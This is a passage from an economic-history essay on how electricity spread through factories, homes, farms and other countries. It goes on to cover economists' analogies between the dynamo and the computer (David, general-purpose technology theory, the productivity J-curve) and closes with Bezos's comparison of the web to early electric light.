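Rearranging the mill probably explains more of the productivity gain. Mills that used only electricity produced about 11 per cent more per worker than mills without it, while those that combined it with steam or water produced only about 1 per cent more. These were different mills, so other differences may have contributed. Damron found no sign that electrified mills ran more night shifts or made better cloth. The best-paid men's wages rose by about 4.5 per cent and the best-paid women's by about 3 per cent, but the lowest wages did not change.

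A mill might have changed its managers or replaced its looms in the same year that it installed motors, and Damron could not find a source of variation in electrification that would rule this out. At least the more productive mills were not the first to switch to electricity. Steam-powered mills switched sooner than water-powered ones, which already had cheap power, and larger mills switched sooner than smaller ones. Of the 136 mills that opened after 1919, 117 used electricity.

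A gain of 10 per cent is half of Crocker's lower figure. In 1,140 other North Carolina factories that Damron could trace between 1915 and 1920, the gain in output per worker was about 25 per cent, although that estimate is less precise. The 10 per cent gain is also small compared with the national rise in output per worker in the 1920s, which was 72 per cent. Motors' share of drive capacity rose by 25 percentage points in that decade. If a quarter of American factories had switched to motors and each had gained 10 per cent, output per worker would have risen by about 2.5 per cent overall, or 7.5 per cent if each had gained 30 per cent.

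Damron cites studies, including one by the economic historian Paul David, that credit electrification with a quarter to half of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity from 1919 to 1929. If that is right, factories that already had motors must have gained much more by changing how they used them.

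## Homes, farms and other countries, 1882–1950

Electric light reached most American homes long after it reached shops, theatres and streets. Paul David writes that only 3 per cent of residences had it in 1899, seventeen years after the Pearl Street station opened. According to an interview republished by Pocket, 8 per cent of Americans lived in homes with electricity in 1907. If electric lighting was in mass use by 1900, it was mainly because people used it at work, in shops and on the street, where someone else paid for it.

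The first households to buy electric light were rich, and not all of them trusted it. After the Edison Company wired the White House in 1891, President Benjamin Harrison and his wife asked the staff to work the switches, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. The White House kept some gas lights until 1902. As late as 1912, the power companies' trade association was aiming a book about appliances at affluent families. The appliances included a corn popper, a stable groomer and a sweating blanket, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Electric Appliances for the 1912 Home*.

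### Appliances in the lamp socket

Many early wired houses had lamp sockets but no other outlets. To use an iron or a fan, people took out a bulb and screwed the appliance's plug into the socket, twisting the cord with every turn. Harvey Hubbell's plug, patented in 1904, came in two parts. One part screwed into the socket and stayed there, and the other, attached to the cord, pulled out. The Museum of Plugs and Sockets' *Classic US outlets* also shows lamp sockets with one or two built-in outlets, which let a family keep the lamp and plug in something else. Wall outlets later made it unnecessary to plug appliances into lamp sockets.

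The claim that the network built for light made later uses possible is truer of these small appliances than of streetcars or most early factory motors, because the generator, street mains, meter and house wiring were already there for the lamps.

Many families lacked current in the daytime. Gantz recounts in *Hotpoint Electric Iron* that Earl Richardson, a meter reader for the power company in Ontario, California, gave customers samples of an electric iron in 1903, when the company supplied power only at night. Richardson persuaded the company to generate all day on Tuesdays, when people ironed, according to the Ontario City Library's *General Electric Ontario Hotpoint Works Collection, 1911-1975*. He began selling the Hotpoint iron in 1905.

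### Why stoves had to wait

The table shows the share of homes with electric light and the number of appliances per 100 homes. The appliance figures come from *Technology as Freedom* (Tobey 1997), a history of household electrification. Tobey's figures also imply the shares of homes with electricity in 1922 and 1929. The later shares come from the census.

| Per 100 homes | 1922 | 1929 | 1940 | 1950 |
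|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric light | 44 | 74 | 79 | 94 |
| Iron | 27 | 60 | 67 | 78 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 14 | 28 | 41 | 51 |
| Washing machine | 10 | 20 | 34 | 48 |
| Refrigerator | 0.1 | 5 | 40 | 67 |
| Stove | 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 16 |

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Heating Equipment and Type of Heating and Cooking Fuel* gives a similar figure for electric cooking in 1950, 15 per cent of households, and shows that more than half cooked with piped gas. Its figure for mechanical refrigerators, 80 per cent of households, is well above Tobey's, perhaps partly because some refrigerators ran on gas.

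Electric stoves faced strong competition from gas, and they also needed heavier wiring than lamps did. Suppose the wires to a few lamp sockets are meant for 6 amperes, or 660 watts at 110 volts. They can supply a 500-watt iron if most of the lamps are off. A 5,500-watt stove at the same voltage would draw 50 amperes. Heat in a wire rises with the square of the current, so the wires would give off about 70 times as much heat as they were designed for. The family would need a separate, heavier circuit, and perhaps a heavier connection to the street.

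Tobey allows for this by also calculating ownership among only the homes that could have used each appliance. For heavy appliances, he excludes homes with only lighting circuits. His two sets of refrigerator figures imply that only about 44 per cent of electrified homes were suitable in 1929, rising to 70 per cent in 1940 and 92 per cent in 1950. These shares are rough, because he estimated the number of suitable homes before 1945 from stove sales, and a refrigerator needs much less current than a stove. But they suggest that many houses wired for lamps could not run heavier appliances.

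Other historians attribute household electrification to families' choices in a private market, which mostly followed patterns set in the 1920s. Tobey credits the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programmes of the 1930s, and especially its housing policies. His table only partly supports this. The number of refrigerators per 100 homes rose from 4.6 in April 1929 to 14 in April 1933, before those policies could have had any effect. But the share of all homes suitable for a refrigerator rose from about 39 per cent in 1933 to 57 per cent in 1940 and 88 per cent in 1950. Housing policy could well have contributed to that rise, though the postwar building boom would have raised the share under almost any policy.

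### The farms that lamps could not pay for

Electric lighting was less economical on country roads than in lower Manhattan because fewer customers shared each mile of line. Suppose a mile of line costs $150 a year in interest and upkeep. Fifty customers along it would each have to contribute $3, while three farms would each have to contribute $50.

A farmhouse with eight 50-watt lamps burning three hours a day uses 438 kilowatt-hours a year. At 3.72 cents a kilowatt-hour, Gould's average price for farm homes in 1937, the family would pay about $16. That is less than a third of its share of the line's cost, before counting the cost of generating the electricity. But a farmer whose irrigation pump uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay $148 at 1.48 cents, Gould's average for farm power and irrigation.

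Private companies' decisions were largely consistent with this arithmetic. Robert Beale, a government economist quoted by NRECA, the association of rural electric co-operatives, wrote in 1940 that the farms with service were mostly along main roads out of cities or in areas where farming needed a lot of power. Irrigated land in California was one example. In areas of general farming, companies rarely built more than a mile or two beyond a town, and they first estimated the profit from each farm along the route. By Gould's figures, power and irrigation accounted for 38 per cent of the electricity that farms bought in 1937. On many of these farms, the pump probably justified building the line, which then also powered the lamps.

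In May 1935 Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration, which made low-interest loans for rural lines, mostly to co-operatives owned by their customers. A co-operative had no outside shareholders to satisfy, and it could plan lines for a whole district instead of choosing the best farms. Private companies also built some of the new lines. Fewer than 10 per cent of farms had electricity in 1930, and a quarter had it by 1940. In 1950 the census found electric light in 78 per cent of farm dwellings, compared with 99 per cent of urban ones.

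Companies had expected to lose money on rural lines, but *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) found that the benefits exceeded the cost even in thinly populated areas. The paper compares counties that got access to the power grid earlier and later between 1930 and 1960. In the short run, electrification increased farm employment, the farm population and rural property values, but it did little for other local businesses. Rural counties with early access kept growing faster for decades after the whole country had electricity. This growth came from farming in remote counties, but near cities the population grew while farm employment fell, which looks more like the spread of suburbs.

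The companies may still have been right about their own profits. If electricity makes a farm worth $500 more, the farmer keeps that gain, and the power company earns only the farmer's monthly payments. The study's main weakness is that planners did not choose sites for power stations and lines at random, so some of the counties they chose might have grown faster anyway.

### Britain's slow decade

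In 1891 the United States had almost 2,000 central stations. Britain had 25 in 1889, by one count that Shiman cites. Its inventors and financiers had been as excited about electric light as anyone, and historians have blamed the lag on cheap gas, a bad law and a stock market crash.

Gas was cheap in London. The city's largest gas company charged about 79 cents per thousand cubic feet in 1883, compared with about $2.25 in New York. An hour of light from one gas jet therefore cost 0.4 cents, less than a third of Clarke's estimate for a lamp-hour at Pearl Street.

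Street lighting faced the same problem. Shiman reckons that a British company, with cheaper coal and labour, could have supplied a Brush arc lamp for about 4.3 cents an hour, compared with 5 cents in America. If each arc lamp replaced five gas lamps:

- London: 4.3 cents for the arc lamp, 2 cents for the gas lamps
- New York in 1885, with gas down to $1.50: 5 cents for the arc lamp, 3.75 cents for the gas lamps

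The London district of Chelsea received a bid for electric lighting at double its gas bill. Many British towns tried arc lamps in 1882 and went straight back to gas.

Shiman does not think price explains everything, because New York was willing to pay three times the price of gas to light its brightest streets with electricity. British local authorities studied costs closely, and one in London invited bids for electric lighting to force down the price of gas. American cities were worse at working out what electric light cost, and more corrupt.

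The gas price was partly a result of law. Shiman attributes only 21 cents of the $1.46 difference between New York and London to the cost of coal and labour, 70 cents to higher profits, and the rest to inefficiency and bribes. Britain had limited gas companies' dividends to 10 per cent and let them pay more only if they cut their prices. American cities had mostly left their gas companies unregulated, so Edison had a much easier price to beat.

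Parliament's Electric Lighting Act of 1882 allowed a local authority to buy out a private electricity company after 21 years, paying only the second-hand value of its equipment and nothing for the profitable business it had built. An authority could also obstruct a private company without supplying any electricity itself. In 1888 Parliament extended the period to 42 years, and many new companies promptly sold shares.

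Kennedy and Delargy (2025), in *The False Start*, argue that a determined company could get around the Act. The local authority's power came from its control of the streets, so a company in Liverpool ran its cables over the roofs. The city bought the company in 1896 for £405,000, giving its shareholders a return of 9.3 per cent a year. Fourteen companies that local authorities bought as going concerns returned 11.1 per cent on average. These returns show that investors' fears were exaggerated, but an investor in 1883 could not have known that. The average also leaves out companies that never started because of the Act. The rush of share sales in 1888 is fairly good evidence that the Act had held some people back.

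Kennedy and Delargy put most of the blame on the crash. In 1882, 39 electrical ventures raised £2.2 million in cash from the British public, about six times what Edison raised before 1886. Nearly half of the £2.2 million went to the Anglo-American Brush company, which owned the British rights to Brush's arc lamps, and to the companies that bought licences from it. In the New Zealand Herald article *Electric Lighting*, a London correspondent wrote that investors would rush at any scheme with "a spark of electricity in it".

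In August the Brush directors used the licence money to pay shareholders a special dividend of 100 per cent and gave themselves a bonus. In December they demanded more money from shareholders to repay undisclosed bank loans. By the end of 1885, all but one of the licensees had closed, after returning less than a tenth of their shareholders' cash. Some dumped their unused equipment on the second-hand market, where it competed with new machines. Robert Hammond, the most capable licensee, had switched to a better generator by another maker, but he could not raise money either and wound up his company in 1885.

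In *Shorting the Future?* (2020), Kennedy and Delargy tested the three explanations against share prices and found that regulation and gas had an "imperceptible impact" on the industry's launch in 1882. Share prices are good evidence of what frightened investors but much weaker evidence of why Chelsea kept its gas lamps, since even an honest and well-funded Brush company would have had to charge twice the price. The crash better explains why Britain had so few capable manufacturers when demand revived after 1888, and why it then bought so much equipment from American and German firms.

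Even so, lighting remained the main use of electricity. Most of the companies formed after 1888 sold light to wealthy districts of London, and they were slower than American companies to look for daytime customers. Meanwhile, the Welsbach mantle, a fabric hood that glowed brightly in a gas flame, gave more light for less gas, and coin-operated meters let gas companies serve people they would not have given credit. The number of gas customers tripled between 1890 and 1914. In 1919 fewer than 6 per cent of British homes had electric wiring.

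### Where power was cheap

In October 1883 William Siemens, who ran the British branch of his family's electrical firm, completed a six-mile electric railway at Portrush in the north of Ireland. The railway relied on water power and was one of the most ambitious early British electrical projects other than lighting. William died that November, and his brother Werner, in Berlin, told the British firm to concentrate on undersea telegraph cables.

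Niagara Falls offered water power on a much larger scale. The Corporation for National Research Initiatives says the 1895 project demonstrated that one hydroelectric station could supply a whole region over high-voltage lines. But the power company's first customer, in August 1895, was the Pittsburgh Reduction Company, later Alcoa, which made aluminium beside the falls. A maker of carborundum, an abrasive produced in electric furnaces, soon followed. Buffalo, the nearest large city, was more than 20 miles away and received no current until late 1896, when its streetcars began using it.

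To make aluminium, workers dissolve its oxide in a bath of molten salts and pass a current through it. The oxygen goes to carbon rods at the top, and liquid metal collects at the bottom. Each kilogram takes at least 2,980 ampere-hours (the charge that a current of 2,980 amperes carries in one hour). At 5 volts, that is about 15 kilowatt-hours:

- at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price of light in about 1890: $3.00
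- at 0.3 cents, or roughly $20 a year for one horsepower day and night: less than 5 cents

Aluminium sold for a little over a dollar a kilogram in the mid-1890s, so a manufacturer could not have paid what lamp customers paid for electricity. It also couldn't use a steam engine without a dynamo, because the process requires electric current. The Pittsburgh company had been running its own steam-driven dynamos since 1888, and cheap water power was a good reason to move.

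These factories suited the power company too. A hydroelectric station buys no coal, so nearly all its costs are fixed. If they come to $30 a year per kilowatt of peak load, a kilowatt-hour costs 3.4 cents for customers with a load factor of 10 per cent, but less than 0.4 cents for a furnace that runs at full power 95 per cent of the time. Unlike lamps, which have to be where people live, a factory can also move to a waterfall.

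Energy prices therefore changed which use came first on a new network, which neither gas nor the law had done in Britain. Where electricity was expensive, lighting came first because its customers could afford it. Cheaper gas delayed electric lighting, and a different law might have sped it up, but no other large use was affordable at 13 or 20 cents. Where electricity cost a fraction of a cent, industries that needed enormous amounts of energy could buy it from the start, but like factory motors, they relied on manufacturers that had grown by supplying lighting.

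Norway had many waterfalls and few people. Its towns, like American ones, first used electricity for lighting, and Hammerfest, in the far north, had electric street lamps by 1891. Large industry soon followed. From 1905 the company Norsk Hydro made fertiliser by blowing air through a huge electric arc, similar to the one in Brush's lamps, to combine the air's nitrogen and oxygen. Its power station at Vemork had a capacity of 108,000 kilowatts when it opened in 1911, enough to run eight 50-watt lamps at once in each of 270,000 houses, in a country of about 2.4 million people.

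## How economists generalised from electricity, 1987–2021

Economists took a new interest in electrification in the late 1980s because computers were not raising productivity as they had expected. In July 1987 Robert Solow, who won the Nobel prize in economics that year, wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The puzzle became known as the Solow paradox, or the productivity paradox. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) puts the growth of American total factor productivity at about 1.4 per cent a year from 1929 to 1966 and 0.04 per cent a year from 1966 to 1989.

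One explanation was that businesses still had too few computers to raise growth much. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that hardware and software added only about 0.26 percentage points a year to growth between 1987 and 1993. Others suspected that the statistics missed improvements in services. David thought both ideas were partly right, but neither explained why growth had collapsed. The shift towards industries whose output is hard to measure, for instance, accounted for no more than about 12 per cent of the slowdown in output per hour.

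### David's argument

David's own explanation came from economic history. In *Computer And Dynamo* (1989) he suggested that in 1900 people might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". A short version, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), became the one that most people cite. As he developed it over the next decade, the argument had five premises:

1. The dynamo and the computer are general-purpose engines, which pay off fully only with new buildings, equipment, skills and ways of organising work.
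2. Businesses adopt such an engine slowly because their old equipment still works. A manufacturer with sound shafts and belts had little reason to scrap them.
3. The engine improves as it spreads and spreads as it improves, so neither process can run far ahead of the other.
4. Early users often spend on better goods and services, and official statistics miss much of the benefit. They took little account, for example, of electric light being safer than gas.
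5. Productivity growth peaks only after more than half of the potential users have switched.

The fifth premise is a matter of algebra. Suppose that a technology cuts each user's costs by a fraction k, and that a share s of an industry uses it. The industry's average cost is then 1 − ks of what it was. If s follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, it rises by rs(1 − s) a year, where r sets the speed, and:

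productivity growth = k × r × s(1 − s) ÷ (1 − ks)

Take a cost saving of 20 per cent and an r of 0.15. Adoption then needs about twenty years to go from 5 per cent to half, roughly as factory motors did after 1899. Productivity growth from the switch is:

- with 5 per cent of the industry switched: 0.14 per cent a year
- with 53 per cent switched (the peak): 0.84 per cent a year
- with 90 per cent switched: 0.33 per cent a year

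David then compared how far the two technologies had spread. Computers supplied 0.56 per cent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9 per cent in 1985 and 13.8 per cent in 1990. Electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the power for driving factory machinery in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904. By the late 1980s America had computerised about as far as its factories had electrified at the start of the century, so Solow was looking for the productivity gains too early.

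David warned in 1989 that the analogy would have many limitations if taken very literally. In 2000 he wrote that the history showed it was too soon to be disappointed in computers, but could not show whether or when productivity would surge. That depended on business decisions and public policies that nobody had yet made.

American output per hour grew much faster from about 1995 to 2004 before slowing again. This is consistent with David's parallel, but by his own rule it doesn't confirm a prediction, because he had not made one. The parallel concerns the delay between buying electric motors and benefiting from them, so it has little to do with lamps and would work equally well if electricity had first been used for elevators.

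### Testing the argument on the 1920s

The argument holds only if the surge in factory productivity in the 1920s came largely from electricity. Total factor productivity growth in manufacturing was about 5 percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the 1910s. David compared industries and reported in 1990 that growth in "secondary" motors, which drove machines on the factory floor, statistically accounted for about half of that increase.

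In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) found that productivity growth had accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups in the 1920s. They used the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth that rises everywhere, like dough with yeast, and growth that appears in scattered places, like mushrooms. The 1920s looked like the yeast pattern, which suggests a common cause. Manufacturers in 15 of 17 groups also came to need less capital per unit of output, and the improvement was greater in industries that had electrified more.

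Comparisons like these cannot separate the effect of motors from that of the new buildings and machines that often came with them. The algebra above also suggests that motors alone do not explain the growth of the 1920s. Even if they had halved the costs of every factory that installed them, growth from the switch would have peaked at about 2.6 per cent a year, and the actual rate was above 5.

David and Wright agree that technology alone cannot adequately explain the surge. More than a million Europeans a year had migrated to the United States in the decade before 1914, until the war and then new laws stopped them. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices in general, were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Factories were also adopting machinery for moving materials and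 Ford's assembly line, which spread partly because Ford let other companies study it. Some of these changes worked better with electricity. For example, a power failure or a careless worker could stop a whole electrified plant, which made reliable long-term employees more valuable. But the end of mass immigration had nothing to do with motors, and if it helped cause the surge, motors may well deserve less than half the credit.

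### Had computers spread too fast to compare?

Jack Triplett, an economist who specialised in measuring prices, objected that computers had become cheaper so much faster than electricity that the timing of one was a poor guide to the other. David replied that critics were comparing the wrong years. The real price of electric power fell by only 1.3 per cent a year from 1892 to 1902, but by 6.8 per cent a year over the next decade and 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920. Sichel estimated that the price of computer services fell by 7.9 per cent a year from 1987 to 1993. Triplett thought this estimate too low, since processors had improved much faster. David answered that software had become so bulky that users got little of the extra speed.

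David also found that secondary motors' share of factory drive grew by 26.2 per cent a year from 1899 to 1914, and computers' share of equipment services by 26.4 per cent a year from 1979 to 1997. The close match depends on an extrapolation, because his data on computers stopped in 1992 and he extended the trend to 1997. The data he had, which rose from 0.56 per cent in 1979 to 18.4 per cent in 1992, give growth of about 31 per cent a year. He thought such matches were more likely to be coincidences than signs of a common mechanism.

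Rousseau and Jovanovic reached the opposite conclusion from Triplett about adoption. They dated the electrical era from 1894 to 1930 and the information technology era from 1971, and found that electricity spread faster and more evenly across industries than information technology. A technology can become cheap quickly and still take a long time to reach every kind of business.

### Why suppliers and users may both hold back

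In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg published a model of why general-purpose technologies might spread slowly even if everyone would gain from them. In the model, a supplier improves the technology, and customers in several industries invest in products or methods that use it. Each side's investment makes the other's more valuable, a relationship they call innovational complementarity. For example, better electric motors gave manufacturers more reason to redesign their factories, which in turn made it more worthwhile to improve motors.

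Suppose a motor manufacturer can spend $10 million on a better motor, and a toolmaker can spend $10 million on redesigning its lathes to use one. The gains before costs are $24 million if both invest and $6 million if only one does. Competition and bargaining split the gains evenly. The table gives each company's profit in millions of dollars, with the motor manufacturer's first.

| | Toolmaker invests | Toolmaker waits |
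|---|---|---|
| Motor manufacturer invests | 2, 2 | −7, 3 |
| Motor manufacturer waits | 3, −7 | 0, 0 |

If the toolmaker invests, the motor manufacturer makes $3 million by waiting and only $2 million by investing. If the toolmaker waits, the motor manufacturer loses $7 million by investing, so it waits in either case. The toolmaker reasons the same way, and the two companies forgo a joint profit of $4 million because each would bear the whole cost of its own investment but receive only half of the gain.

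If the joint gain rises to $30 million, each company makes $5 million when both invest, more than the $3 million it would make if only the other invested. But if either expects the other to wait, it will wait too. Each now needs only some assurance that the other will invest, such as a large advance order, rather than a better way of dividing the money.

More customers make the problem worse. When a printer buys motors, the supplier has more reason to improve them, which helps textile mills, but the printer does not consider the mills' gain when deciding whether to buy. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that private companies would tend to innovate too little and too late. One remedy is for a single firm to supply both a technology and the products that depend on it. Edison's companies made lamps as well as dynamos, and Detroit Edison lent factories their motors.

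### Which industry goes first

In a 1998 study of diffusion, Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg examined the order in which industries adopt a general-purpose technology. In their model, an industry has to develop its own complementary products before the new technology outperforms the one it already uses. Industries adopt early if they have a large market, would gain a lot by replacing the old technology, and can develop the complementary products cheaply.

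Lamps had the advantage over factory motors by these criteria, because they could take over gas lighting's market and even use its fixtures, while owners had to rearrange their factories to get the full benefit of motors.

An early adopter can also make the technology affordable for others. Suppose that a new component costs $10 to make until the industry has produced 100,000 of them, then $5, and then $2 after the first million. Three industries might use it:

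- hearing-aid makers want 100,000 and would pay up to $12 each
- radio makers want 1 million and would pay up to $6
- car makers want 10 million and would pay up to $2.50

Hearing-aid makers buy a component at $10. Their purchases bring its cost down to $5, so radio makers buy it, and their purchases bring the cost down to $2, so car makers buy it too. Without hearing aids, the cost would stay at $10 and nobody would buy the component.

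That conclusion assumes that the manufacturer never sells at a loss. With patient investors, it could skip hearing aids and sell to radio makers at $6 from the start. It would lose $4 on each of the first 100,000 components, or $400,000, and make $1 on each of the next 900,000, or $900,000. So either an eager first customer or investors who believe in the later customers can pay for the expensive early period.

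The first customers also have to need roughly what later customers need, but the cities and shops that bought arc lighting did not.

### Steam, transistors and computers

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, first used in 1712, pumped water out of a coal mine near Dudley in England. It wasted more than 99 per cent of the energy in its fuel. This hardly mattered at a coal mine, where the owner could burn coal too poor to sell and the alternatives were to use horses or let the mine flood. James Watt's more efficient engines sold well from the late 1770s to Cornish copper and tin mines, which had to bring in coal by sea. Versions that could turn factory machinery followed in the 1780s. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts calculated in 2004 that steam contributed little to British productivity growth until after 1830, more than a century after Newcomen's first engine.

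Helpman and Trajtenberg used the transistor as their own example. Scientists at Bell Telephone Laboratories built the first one in December 1947, and by the end of 1952 an American company was selling a hearing aid that contained one. Earlier hearing aids used vacuum tubes, which needed bulky batteries that the wearer had to keep replacing, and people would pay a lot for a smaller device that used less power. Bell's researchers had been looking for something to use in telephone exchanges, but telephone companies were slower to use transistors there because, like David's factory owners, they already had a vast amount of equipment that worked. The American armed forces were also early customers and paid for much of the transistor's initial development and production.

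Governments were the first customers for computers. The US Army paid for ENIAC to calculate the paths of artillery shells, and in 1951 the Census Bureau took the first UNIVAC, one of the earliest computers sold commercially. These buyers could spend far more than an ordinary business, so computers fit the idea of a first user willing to pay a high price, but there were too few buyers to call this a mass use.

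According to David, the designers of the microprocessor, which puts a computer's central circuits on one chip, were trying to make a more flexible portable calculator. Specialised chips turned out to do that job more cheaply. A first use can therefore prompt a technology's development even if the technology is poorly suited to it.

David even thought the personal computer's generality had delayed its benefits. In the 1970s many offices bought machines that did only word processing. In the mid-1980s offices replaced these machines with personal computers because they expected to run new software on the computers. But many companies added personal computers to their existing systems, sometimes using them as little more than screens for a central computer. David compared this to group drive, in which manufacturers added motors to their factories but kept many of the shafts.

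Steam engines, transistors and computers all had demanding early buyers, but pumping engines in mines and transistors in hearing aids did not create a supply network for later users. Those users benefited instead from cheaper designs and experienced manufacturers. This supports version (c) of the claim about light only in its looser sense, in which lighting passed on know-how rather than a network.

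More examples would add little support for the pattern, because economists call a technology general-purpose only after it has spread. Suppose that 100 technologies start in a narrow use with an eager buyer, and five go on to spread widely. A list of general-purpose technologies would show that all five began narrowly, even though only one in twenty technologies that began that way spread widely. Even fuel cells had an eager buyer in the 1960s, when NASA used them in its Gemini spacecraft. David and Wright had a different worry about such lists, which had grown to include lasers and the factory system. They wrote that history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

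### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described David's delay more exactly in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a company adopts a general-purpose technology, it also spends money on training, new procedures and new products. National statistics count the cost of much of this work but not the asset it creates. Measured productivity is therefore too low while companies build the asset and too high once they use it.

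Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the business instead of making goods. Their work is worth what they would otherwise have produced, so it creates an asset worth 20 units. In the third year, all 100 workers return to production and make 106 units. Of the extra 6 units, 4 are an ordinary return on the asset.

| Year | Goods produced | Value of redesign work | Measured productivity | Productivity counting the asset |
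|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 106 | 0 | 106 | 102 |

The last figure is 106 units of output divided by 104 units of input, because the company is now using the asset as well as its workers. Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent and then jumps by 18 per cent, even though the company has actually become about 2 per cent more efficient.

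Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting hidden investment connected with computers and software would raise the level of American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9 per cent. They inferred the size of that investment partly from companies' share prices. This method is reasonable if investors judge well, but it would have found much hidden value in Britain's Brush companies in early 1882, when investors overvalued them. A company that wastes two years on a useless redesign also has a dip in productivity, so a dip is weak evidence that a rise will follow.

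Electrification itself may not have produced much of a J-curve, if Fiszbein and colleagues are right that factories gained quickly once they had cheap power.

### The patent test

Some economists doubted that electricity met the definition at all. If a technology prompts inventions in many industries, later patents in many fields should cite the original ones. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004) used three million American patents to develop measures of this kind, including one called generality:

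generality = 1 − (sum of the squared shares of citations from each field)

If 80 per cent of the citations to a patent come from electrical patents and 20 per cent from chemical ones, its generality is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.32. If they come equally from four fields, it is 0.75.

In *Was electricity a general purpose technology?*, Moser and Nicholas (2004) applied such measures to patents obtained by publicly traded companies in the 1920s. Electrical patents drew on a wide range of earlier work, but later inventors cited them less often than chemical patents, and in a narrower range of fields. Moser and Nicholas rejected the idea that electricity was a general-purpose technology. Their study is a serious challenge to that idea because it tests the property at the centre of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, and because it compares electricity with other technologies of the same period, which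 most histories of electrification do not.

Patent citations miss a lot, including improvements that no one had reason to patent, such as a manufacturer's better arrangement of his lathes. American patents did not print citations until 1947, so the test mostly shows which inventions of the 1920s still interested inventors decades later. Petralia (2018) notes that a method for recombining genes has passed a patent test of this kind. He argues that if this method passes and electricity fails, either no technology fully meets the theory's criteria or the measures are wrong. The second possibility seems more likely.

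In *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology*, Kander, Enflo and Schön (2007) looked for stable long-run relationships between electrification and productivity in Swedish industry, arguing that patents were the wrong way to study productivity. Electrification clearly raised output per unit of energy in branches that used electricity for several purposes. But energy was a small part of most manufacturers' costs, so this is weak evidence that electricity caused a general surge in productivity.

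### The same technology in other countries

If electricity raised productivity wherever it spread, other countries should have had surges too. David and Wright thought Britain and Japan did. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 0.6 per cent a year before the First World War and 1.9 per cent a year from 1924 to 1937. In Japan, growth rose from 2.2 to 4.3 per cent a year in the 1920s and then fell back. Many small Japanese workshops went straight from hand work to electric motors without ever having a steam engine.

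Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, at first gave this view qualified support. They found that output per worker accelerated as electricity spread in the United States, Britain and Japan, but not in Germany, whose electrical manufacturers were among the best in the world. The timing of the accelerations also fitted David's account poorly. After they separated the long-term trend from booms and slumps, most of the American acceleration fell between 1906 and 1924, when group drive was still common. In Japan, output per worker grew by only 0.4 per cent a year from 1916 to 1927 and by 3.1 per cent a year over the next eleven years, so the surge came mainly in the 1930s. David and Wright had relied on different Japanese estimates, but acknowledged that an older set also showed slow growth in the 1920s.

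Ristuccia and Solomou became much more critical in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* (2014), which added data on France. They found no general boost to productivity from electric power. They doubted that knowing a technology is general-purpose helps much in predicting growth, because the gains differed so widely between countries and industries.

David and Wright had already argued that such differences arise because the gains depend on what else a country has. American high schools were turning out workers who could follow written instructions and learn new routines, while Britain's apprenticeships were declining and nothing adequate had replaced them. This explanation is plausible and agrees with David's first premise, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any country without a surge will have lacked something. To predict productivity growth,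 an economist would have to specify beforehand which complementary investments matter and measure whether businesses are making them.

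## The electric light as an argument about the web and AI, 1994–2025

While economists compared computers with factory motors, some people in the computer industry took more interest in the lamp. In October 1994 the technology magazine *Upside* asked five of them what the average home would have connected to its communication lines by the end of the decade. Nathan Myhrvold, who ran advanced technology at Microsoft, expected many different devices. "Electricity was first billed as a dedicated lighting system," he said, but people now plugged all kinds of things into it. He thought home security systems, computers and televisions would share information lines in the same way. (Elon University's database of predictions lists the remark under Gordon Bell, a computer designer who also took part, and dates the article to 1995. The answers it reproduces show that Myhrvold said it.)

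Myhrvold claimed only that a network sold for one purpose can take on others. This is true of the wires in American homes, at least for small appliances. He did not say which use would pay for the lines. Microsoft hoped to sell software for the new devices, so it stood to gain if there were many kinds.

### Bezos and the washing machine of 1908

Jeff Bezos, the founder and chief executive of Amazon, made a longer argument in early 2003 at TED, a conference in Monterey, California. Internet shares had crashed, and people were comparing the boom to a gold rush. Bezos (2003), in *The electricity metaphor for the web's future*, preferred to compare it to the early electrical industry. A gold rush ends when the gold runs out, he said, whereas every invention creates openings for more. His argument had four steps:

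1. Companies wired homes for lighting and weren't thinking about appliances.
2. Appliances then used the same wires, awkwardly at first. A family ran a cord from the washing machine on the porch to a lamp socket indoors.
3. The web also grew on infrastructure built for something else, the long-distance telephone network.
4. The web in 2003 was as crude as a washing machine of 1908, so most of the innovation was still to come.

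The first step is about half right. Families did buy light, but canvassers had counted elevators and sewing machines for Edison in 1880, so Edison, who designed the first network, was already thinking about motors. A separate local company owned the Pearl Street station and its wires, although Bezos also said that the company that became General Electric paid to dig up the streets of lower Manhattan. The division between equipment makers and local power companies lasted. *Comparing the Electrical and Digital Revolutions* (2025), a post on the historian David Nye's blog After the American Century, describes how General Electric and Westinghouse sold equipment to local power companies and owned shares in some of them, but never dominated that part of the industry.

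Bezos was more accurate about the second step. Irons and fans did run from lamp sockets, and in 1917, when Sears was urging customers to use their electricity "for more than light", households still used it mostly for light. But he was wrong that nobody had invented a better connection by 1908, since Hubbell had patented his two-part plug in 1904. He also left out stoves and other heavy appliances that lighting circuits could not supply. His claim that the light bulb "wired the world" overlooked the streetcar companies and factories that generated their own current.

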